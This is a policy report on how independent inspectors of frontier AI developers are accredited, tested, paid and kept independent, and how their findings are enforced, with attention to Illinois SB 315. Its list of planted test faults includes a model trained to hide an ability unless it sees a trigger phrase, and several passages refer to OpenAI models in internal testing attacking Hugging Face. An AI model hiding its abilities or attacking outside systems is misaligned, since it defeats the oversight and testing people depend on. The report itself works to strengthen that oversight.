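Existing accreditation bodies have long experience of checking impartiality and records, and peer review helps their decisions gain acceptance elsewhere. But they accredit firms against published standards, which take time to develop. ISO/IEC 42006, which governs the bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, came out 19 months after that standard, and frontier models change a great deal in that time.

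A federal licensor could set one standard for the whole country and get classified advice about weapons. It would also be open to political pressure, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who could decide which inspectors stayed in business. Government inspectors, such as CAISI's, would not need a licence or depend on developers for fees. But they would face the same political pressure, and CAISI may have too few resources. If SAFA, the industry's planned standards body, qualified auditors instead, developers would be in charge of approving their own inspectors.

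*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should have the government oversee private auditors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks, finance them through fees from developers that opt in, and assign them to audits. The proposal's main attraction is that developers would no longer pick their own inspectors.

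The weak point is that developers choose whether to opt in, so one with something to hide could stay out and keep choosing its own inspector. The clearinghouse would also have a reason to overlook poor work by auditors it had accredited and assigned, so somebody else should check its decisions, just as accreditors now check one another.

Dividing the job may be better than giving it all to one body. Accreditation bodies could check inspectors' independence, record-keeping and procedures, which they already know how to do. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which test frontier models, could set and run the tests of inspectors' technical skill. Legislatures would then only have to decide when a developer must use an inspector who has passed both the checks and the tests. This would also meet the industry's objection, since a state could recognise the same qualifications as everyone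 else.

### What competence means when few people have it

The shortage of inspectors isn't new. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of an earlier US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Speakers at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* said that independent assessors already exist but that the field is "dramatically under-resourced". Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it has a stake in IVOs succeeding, but the shortage is also clear from how few people have worked inside frontier developers.

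Skilled inspectors also need computing power. The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Three equally skilled investigators without those credits could not have searched the transcripts in the same way. An accreditor should therefore ask both who works for an inspector and how it will get the computing power it needs.

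A strict experience requirement would leave very few inspectors, most of whom learned their skills at the companies they would inspect or have friends there, while a lax one would let in people who can't tell a good test from a bad one. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from the whole AI industry could make the shortage worse, depending on how the Under Secretary interprets it. AB 1405's approach seems better because it keeps people away from the work they recently did at a particular company without excluding everyone who has worked in the industry.

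Defining competence by task also helps. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Among the six requirements on hacking in the worked example, assessing containment takes someone who can break out of a computer network, and assessing incident response takes someone who can run a drill and question staff afterwards. Different firms could be accredited for each. A developer would then need a team of inspectors, and each report would have to state who did what.

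The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from outsourcing audits, though they may bring in individual experts. Subcontracting seems necessary for frontier models because no existing organisation is likely to have first-rate specialists in all of biology, hacking, model training and corporate governance.

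### Testing inspectors with planted faults

Years of experience are an indirect measure of an auditor's skill. A witness audit, in which an observer watches the auditor work, is more direct. The observer can see whether the auditor follows the procedure, but can't see what the auditor misses without knowing what is wrong with the company.

Planting faults removes this limitation. A government institute could build an imitation developer with a test environment, logs, incident files, a written safety framework and a small model. It would then add faults such as these:

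- a route to the internet through an approved server
- a gap of ten minutes in the logs
- a key that opens a system outside the authorised list
- an incident that staff marked as fixed without changing anything
- a model that researchers have trained to hide an ability unless it sees a particular phrase

The candidates get the same access and number of days. Most of the imitation company should be sound, because an inspector who reports everything as faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. The examiner counts the faults each candidate finds and the false alarms.

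Testing an inspector uses the same statistics as testing a model. An inspector who finds 18 of 20 faults has a detection rate of 90% in the exercise, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as about 72%. To show with the same confidence that an inspector finds at least 90% of such faults, the test needs 29 faults and the inspector must find them all. Twenty-nine independent faults are a lot to hide in one imitation company, so an accreditor might have to combine several exercises.

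A high score would show only that a candidate can find faults like the planted ones. Real faults may be stranger, and examiners can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Candidates will also know that they are taking an exam and may look harder than they would late in a routine visit. Former candidates will tell others what the faults were, so the institute would need new ones for each exam.

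The examiner could reduce the second problem by planting a few harmless faults during a real inspection, such as a spare key that opens only a decoy system, with the agreement of one senior person at the developer. The developer must not learn which faults the examiner has chosen earlier than necessary, because it would like its inspector to look good. Someone must remove the faults afterwards.

Real failures also provide evidence of an inspector's competence. The reviewers who had checked every version of NEAR AI's software since July missed both flaws behind November's breach. After a similar breach at a developer that passed inspection, the accreditor should reopen the inspector's file and work out whether a competent inspector with the same access would have found the flaw. One miss may be bad luck, but an inspector who repeatedly misses faults that others find should lose accreditation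 for that task.

Neither California law requires an examination of this kind, but SB 813 allows the agency to include one in its criteria. The results should be public and broken down by task. If they stayed secret, a developer could choose the inspector least likely to find anything, and readers of the report could not tell.

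## Who chooses and pays the inspector

A skilled inspector can still have reasons not to report the faults they find. If the developer chooses and pays the inspector, and can hire a different one next year, the inspector may lose a client by writing a harsh report. Even without a bribe, an inspector who wants the contract renewed can spend fewer days on the area that looks worst, accept a weak explanation, or write "room for improvement" where an inspector with no stake in the contract would have written "failed".

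Companies normally hire their own auditors. In every audit market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues when they wrote *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited company hired its auditor directly. The six companies that signed the White House accord are also choosing their own auditors.

### Enron, PIP and Boeing

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's partners noted in early 2001 that the fees could reach $100 million a year. When one of the firm's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2002 that Enron's board had failed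 to ensure the auditor's independence, because it let Andersen also do consulting and internal audit work. A ban on consulting like the one in ISO/IEC 42006 would have removed most of the $27 million but left the $25 million audit fee, which Andersen could also lose by displeasing Enron.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice recorded in 2017 that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. The court held that EU law did not require a certifier to do these things unless there was evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Having someone else pay the inspector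 might not have helped, because even an inspector with no stake in the outcome would have missed the fraud if it had read only the same documents.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transport committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's arrangement with Boeing created inherent conflicts of interest that had jeopardised public safety. Some of the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA knew that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, but they didn't tell the agency. Inspectors employed by the company they inspect may worry that reporting problems will harm their careers, even though they have no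 client to lose. A government AI institute that borrowed developers' staff because it had too few of its own would have the same problem.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on remedies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

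Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

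- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

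Near the end, the researchers also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

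Under the old system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit on airborne particles, but levels were above the limit in 59% of back-checks. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants where somebody else had chosen and paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

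Plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its worst penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few exceptionally dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

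The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much any one part would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The parts probably also need one another. A plant can still pay off an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor who faces back-checks but relies on plants for work still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

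### What carries over to a handful of developers

Gujarat was an almost ideal place for this reform, with hundreds of plants, 42 audit firms in the first year, and measurements that a second laboratory could repeat. Frontier AI, by contrast, has few developers and few organisations able to inspect them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations, has only twelve members (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

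Random assignment is still possible, but less effective. Suppose five organisations can assess a developer's monitoring, and three have recent ties to the developer. The draw is then between the other two, and the developer can easily stay on good terms with both. New inspectors also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to invest in understanding the client.

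Back-checks would work well for tests of AI systems, because a second inspector can send the same requests to the same version of a model and compare the counts. But a 20% sample is too small when there are few verdicts. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one checked, while an inspector who gives a single false verdict has only a 20% chance. There are so few developers that repeating every test that concerns a severe risk would be affordable.

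Accuracy bonuses are harder to copy because they require a correct answer to check the inspector's verdict against. If two inspectors disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, neither verdict can serve as that answer, and a bonus for agreement would reward each for guessing the other's verdict. A bonus could instead depend on how many deliberately planted faults an inspector finds, because those faults are known in advance.

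The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to AI evaluators at all, because auditors in Gujarat were making up readings and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of Anthropic's own risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it relied on was weak evidence. An inspector eager to please the developer would be unlikely to have published that. For AI, the greater danger is probably that developers influence what inspectors can examine and publish.

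### What developers control now

In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions for credible assessments inside AI companies. Two months later, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of a six-week project that begins this month. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses internally to detect behaviour such as deception.

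| Condition in the open letter | Terms of the OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts. No frontier developer owns or governs them or gives them other significant business, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings | Transluce takes no fee and controls its report. OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, which may say where they disagree | OpenAI has chosen four organisations |
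| Evaluators publish their methods, access, terms and findings, with time-limited redactions only for critical interests such as security. They can speak freely to the board | Transluce has published its main terms. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A board committee gets the full report |
| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | The announcement mentions no such protection |
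| Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant more |

The restriction on internal-only models is the most worrying term, because the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal testing. If Transluce finds a similar danger in an unreleased model, the board committee will learn of it but the public won't. Transluce will, however, publish which access requests OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see what Transluce couldn't examine.

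Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even if it takes no money. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI is offering less than it promised.

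Developers can also influence when findings are published. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but the delay should have a fixed limit. Otherwise a slow repair could delay a bad report until after a launch.

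### Payment in computing credits

An inspector who refuses a fee may still need the developer's computers. The investigation at OpenAI used $400,000 in free credits, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire light audit would cost. *California is deciding who may verify AI* points out that the same company supplied the tool, funded the work and was its subject. METR discloses that the big developers have also given it access and credits for its research and engineering, so losing a developer's goodwill could disrupt more of its work than a single inspection.

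Credits for using a developer's models cost the developer less than their list price, so it would be wasteful to make inspectors buy them with donations. But the developer can stop supplying them. A contract could fix the amount before work begins and forbid the developer to reduce it, whatever the inspector finds. Inspectors should also have money to use a rival's models, so that they don't have to rely on the model under inspection to read its own transcripts.

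### Staff and investors

People who know how to inspect a frontier developer often come from one or leave to join one. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluations, AEF-1, checks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mainly criticizes this check for missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the question about simultaneous employment was truthfully answered "No". Someone who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a METR report that assessed the company.

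Scientific journals' disclosure rules cover past competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months. An AI inspector could disclose interests from the same period and any talks about future work. Anyone discussing a job with the developer should leave the inspection team.

Ownership can also bias an assessor against the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of its four assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire might seem to have a reason to be hard on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

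He also doubts that charitable funding makes evaluators independent, because some of the donors have invested in AI companies. His evidence is about connections and doesn't show that they changed any finding. But an inspection is meant to reassure strangers, who can't see an evaluator's motives. Publishing donors' stakes in AI companies would let readers judge for themselves.

### The case for reputation and liability

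Some of these rules would be unnecessary if dishonest inspection were bad for business. An inspector sells credibility, so one scandal can ruin its business. Andersen lost most of its clients within months of its indictment over Enron, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A market with a few well-known inspectors may strengthen the incentive to be honest, since each has more to lose. Some inspectors can also survive offending a developer. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence.

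Miles Brundage expects that corporate customers, insurers and investors may demand audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). A listed developer that skipped audits might face shareholder lawsuits after an accident. Pressure from insurers is especially promising because they lose money when an inspector is too lenient. If an insurer chose the inspector, the developer couldn't pick a lenient one.

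Reputation works only if people can tell good inspectors from bad ones, though, and serious failures may be too rare for that. Suppose a careful inspector's clients each have a 1% chance of a public disaster per year, and a lenient inspector's have a 3% chance. If each inspector has three clients, then over five years the careful one has an 86% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 63% chance, so buyers could easily think the two are equally good.

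An inspector also has a reputation among the companies that might hire it, and those companies may prefer a lenient inspector. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose. A few well-known agencies dominate the credit rating market, but their ratings were still unreliable before the 2008 financial crisis.

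Courts can take years to hold an inspector liable. French authorities discovered the fraud at PIP in 2010, eleven years before the Paris ruling against its certifier. A small non-profit inspector also can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a billion-dollar lawsuit deters it little more than the threat of one just large enough to bankrupt it. Reputation and liability can supplement other safeguards, but they're too weak to replace them.

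### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on pay that depends on the verdict | Direct rewards for a pass | Fear of losing the next contract |
| Rotation | Long friendships and stale habits | The developer's choice of successor |
| Pooled funding | Developers withholding fees after a bad report | The choice of inspector, unless the pool also assigns one |
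| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient inspector | Job offers, and a very small pool to draw from |
| Government payment | Dependence on developers' fees | Political pressure and tight budgets |

Every contract should ban pay that depends on the inspection's result, which costs nothing to do. The ban should still allow bonuses for accuracy, whether the verdict is pass or fail. But it does little by itself, because an inspector on a flat fee can still lose the client over an unfavorable verdict.

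Rotating inspectors seems to be a weak safeguard, judging by Gujarat, where a limit of three years per plant had not prevented widespread false reports. It could still help inside AI companies, where evaluators may spend months sharing an office with the people they assess. Replacing the individual evaluators every year or two while keeping the same inspection organisation would preserve most of its knowledge of the systems.

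Pooled funding and random assignment should be combined, as they were in the experiment. At $1 million for each moderately thorough audit, examining all six signatories of the accord would cost at least $6 million a year, and repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.2 million, which are trivial sums for these companies. Control of the pool is a harder problem, because developers that ran it could cut its budget after an embarrassing year. An outside body should therefore set the contributions, and the law should make them compulsory, unlike those to the proposed federal clearinghouse.

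Government payment removes the commercial conflict most completely. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office and EU member states to support assessors through grants and competitions. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and therefore risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. The EU already has a panel of 60 independent experts who can trigger the Commission's investigative powers by alerting it to a dangerous model. However, public funding has to cover enough staff and computing for the work, or the government will rely on the developer as the FAA relied on Boeing.

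None of these remedies addresses the problem with PIP, which was that the inspector did not look in the right place. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Whoever pays the inspector should therefore let the inspector or a regulator set the scope, and require tests of the actual system.

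The strongest arrangement for frontier AI would probably be a compulsory pool that assigns inspectors for about three years, pays them in advance, and has a second team repeat the most important tests. This needs legislation, and until it passes, the companies in the accord could borrow some rules from American financial auditing. Since 2002, a committee of a listed company's board has had to hire the auditor, so that managers don't choose who checks their work. The company must also announce when its auditor leaves and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor.

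The accord calls for an independent board committee, but the committee may not meet until a month after the company hires its auditor. So managers will probably choose the first auditors, and each committee should review that choice at its first meeting.

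## What follows from a finding

An inspector with no stake in the verdict can report a failure without fear, but the finding changes nothing unless someone acts on it. The developer may repair the fault, dispute it or ignore it, and its choice will depend largely on the consequences of ignoring it. Certifiers of management systems have long had fixed steps for handling failures. Most of these steps suit AI, but the deadlines are too long.

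### Grading a finding

Certifiers grade nonconformities as major or minor. A *major nonconformity* affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, according to the ISO definition reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Major nonconformity*. A *minor* one does not affect this capability, according to International Accreditation Service (2021). Several minor findings about the same requirement can amount to a major one, because together they may reveal a systemic failure.

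The rules for handling findings are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which the Department of Standards Malaysia has issued as a national standard. The auditor must tie each finding to a specific requirement and cite the evidence, and may not record a failure as an "opportunity for improvement". An audit leader who sees an immediate and significant risk must report it to the client straight away and, if possible, to the certifier.

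A code for frontier AI could make that last case a third grade, *critical*. Applied to the requirements on hacking in the worked example, with invented deadlines, the grades might work like this:

| Grade | Example | What the developer must do | Effect on an existing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The logs miss seven of 500 planted actions, none of them a network connection | Fix the cause within 30 days | Stays in force, with the open finding listed |
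| Major | In a drill, staff take three hours to stop a run | Fix the cause within 14 days and pass a new drill | Suspended if the developer misses the deadline |
| Critical | A test environment has an open route to the internet | Stop all tests there at once | Suspended the same day |

### Agreeing and checking the repair

A *correction* repairs the fault, and a *corrective action* removes its cause. Closing the route to the internet is a correction. If the route was open because nobody reviews changes to the server, the corrective action is to start reviewing them. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the client has to work out the cause without suggestions from the auditor. The certifier then decides whether the client's answer is acceptable and checks whether it worked.

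Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. If it can't do this within six months of the main audit, it has to repeat that audit. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the client's plan for correcting it. A case described by European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, shows the weakness of this rule. A company added missing topics to the template for its management review and promised to use the new method the following year. The certifier closed the finding and issued the certificate. The objection was that it had knowingly certified a company that did not yet meet every requirement.

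Delaying the check on a repair may be tolerable when the finding concerns the agenda of an annual meeting. But an AI developer could release several models before anyone checked, so an inspector should verify every repair before issuing a first certificate. The retest should also use new tasks, in case the developer has fixed only the failures found in the first test.

### Suspension, withdrawal and appeal

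Someone other than the auditor decides what happens to the certificate. The certifier must suspend it if the client has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements, or won't allow audits on schedule. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the client still hasn't solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows it to exclude the failing part of the business.

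DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* allows the certifier to suspend a client for reasons that include unpaid fees, misuse of DNV's mark, or evidence from authorities that the client's management system proved ineffective in a serious accident. In grave cases, DNV can withdraw a certificate without suspending it first.

A client that disagrees with a finding can first argue with the auditor, who must record any disagreement the two of them can't resolve and refer it to the certifier. The client can then appeal against the certifier's decision, normally within 21 days at DNV. Nobody who did the audit or made the decision can handle the appeal, but the certifier remains responsible for the outcome. Outsiders who think a certifier has been too lenient can file a complaint.

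Many disputes about AI tests should be easy to settle. If the developer says the inspector miscounted harmful answers, a second inspector can recount them. If the developer and the inspector disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, a second inspector should judge the same evidence without knowing the first verdict. Any emergency measures should stay in place during the appeal. Otherwise a developer could appeal every finding to gain time until its next model came out.

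### Illinois SB 315

None of these steps has legal force unless a law or contract requires the certificate. Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring audits of frontier developers. The bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

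The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as California's law. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

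The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of live systems, so a developer could argue that documents are enough.

The auditor's signed report must cover:

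- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and audits
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- who did the audit, how, with what information and with what conflicts of interest

The act leaves "substantially", "material" and "internal controls" undefined. While the act was still a bill, a representative of the industry group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. Auditors could make these determinations less subjective by agreeing before 2028 on grades like those above and treating every major or critical finding as a material deviation.

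Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

A bad report leads to a fine only if the Attorney General, who alone can enforce these penalties, sues. A developer faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if it breaks its own framework, skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident or misleads the public about its compliance. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes, so the fine is a weak deterrent, and the publicity may worry such a company more.

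### Full marks for a weak framework

An audit under the Illinois act can find full compliance with a weak framework. The auditor checks whether the developer's framework covers the required subjects and whether the developer does what it promised there. Vague promises are therefore less risky for the developer, as they are under California's law. A developer that promises quarterly tests and misses one may have a deviation noted in its audit report, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" and tests once a year can pass.

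Akerman, a law firm, compares mandatory transparency to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends it as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But people who live near a laboratory that has an accident, or who are victims of a cyberattack, can't opt out of the risk the way investors can decline to buy shares in a badly run company.

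The auditor still has some ways to expose a weak framework. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model. If the framework describes such a review, the auditor can check whether it took place. The auditor could also list every promise that was too vague to check, so that readers could distinguish a company that kept 40 precise promises from one that kept five and made 35 vague ones.

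The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. It rejects the objection from groups such as NetChoice that audits are premature, arguing that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the audit is fairly modest. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

### Boards, buyers, insurers and courts

Other bodies could also act on a finding. The board committees that the White House accord calls for could press managers to fix a fault, but they have until the end of January to start meeting. California and EU law already allow fines, but Illinois's compulsory audits can't lead to any before 2028.

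Buyers can refuse to deal with a developer that fails an inspection. Companies already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, and in April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to include terms on testing and monitoring in AI contracts. These conditions mostly concern the product being bought, but a large customer could ask for more, such as a right to cancel if an inspector reports a critical finding anywhere in the company. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* predicts that procurement teams and insurers will use documents like those the act requires to judge companies that deploy AI. Airia sells AI governance tools, so it would benefit if they did.

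Insurers can use a finding to set premiums. If an assessment shows that the yearly chance of a $10 million claim is 1% instead of 3%, the expected cost falls from $300,000 to $100,000 a year, and the insurer can lower the premium. Insurers have begun to cover AI on a small scale. In 2025, some at Lloyd's of London started insuring companies against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, after the start-up Armilla had assessed the tools. Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $50 billion loss has an expected cost of $50 million a year, but nobody has the claims history to estimate that chance, and few insurers could pay for the loss.

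Legal protection can be a reward for passing an inspection. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects some companies that discover their own violations through internal review while substantially following NIST's AI framework, but it does not reward passing an outside inspection. Illinois offers no immunity to a developer that passes its audit. It will accept compliance with an equivalent federal regime that it has designated. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that this regime must include independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not impose.

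Protecting certified firms from liability could give them a reason to invite inspectors in before any law requires it, but if certification were lenient, it would also deprive victims of compensation. A safer version would lower the penalties for faults that a developer reported and fixed promptly, while leaving victims free to sue. The Illinois act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so a published audit report could be used as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

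### How much to publish

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but keeps nearly everything else confidential. A customer may therefore never learn of a suspension without asking, and even then may not learn the reason.

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, since some details would help attackers or competitors. The law firm Cooley (2026), which advises companies on audits, warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the process. This matters to the public because a company that expects every criticism to appear in court may prefer an auditor who writes little down.

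A certificate that says only that a developer passed doesn't show whether it passed barely or easily. A summary is better, but under the Illinois act the developer publishes it and can put the favorable findings first. The act prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

Illinois's redacted report is a sensible compromise with one serious gap. The act doesn't give the state a clear right to an unredacted copy, and it should. The developer chooses the redactions, which must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe and justify them where it can, but no one else has to approve them. Even when the Attorney General asks for the report, the act provides for access "with redactions". The state could hold an unredacted copy safely, because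 the act exempts any such copy in the state's hands from public records requests.

A better rule would be to immediately publish each requirement, its verdict and the grade of any finding, but hold back dangerous technical details until the developer has fixed the fault. The auditor would state whether the redactions change the conclusion, and the regulator would get the full text.

Developers may also learn of faults before any of these rules apply. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the legal duty begins. That would help them fix problems early, although the act wouldn't require them to publish the results.

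### Who can stop a release

The Illinois act gives nobody the power to stop a release because of an audit finding. The audit is annual and not tied to any launch, so a developer could release a model the day after receiving a very critical report. From January 2027 the act forbids large developers to develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, whatever the audit found. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

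A certifier can withdraw its certificate, but the developer can carry on without one unless a law or customer requires one. A board can order its managers to wait, though the accord doesn't oblige it to. The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal power, since it can restrict or recall a general-purpose model. An inspector's finding could give it grounds to act.

The argument against giving inspectors a veto is that they make mistakes. Even a well-designed test can fail a good model, and a delay may keep a useful medical or security tool from people who need it. An inspector with a veto would also come under heavy pressure from developers and their competitors. But if nobody can act until the next annual report, the danger may continue even after a critical finding.

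A short automatic hold would avoid the worst problems of both approaches. After a critical finding, the developer would have to suspend the affected activity for, say, 14 days while a second inspector repeated the test. Only a regulator could extend the hold, and the developer could appeal. The hold should cover internal use as well as public release, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.
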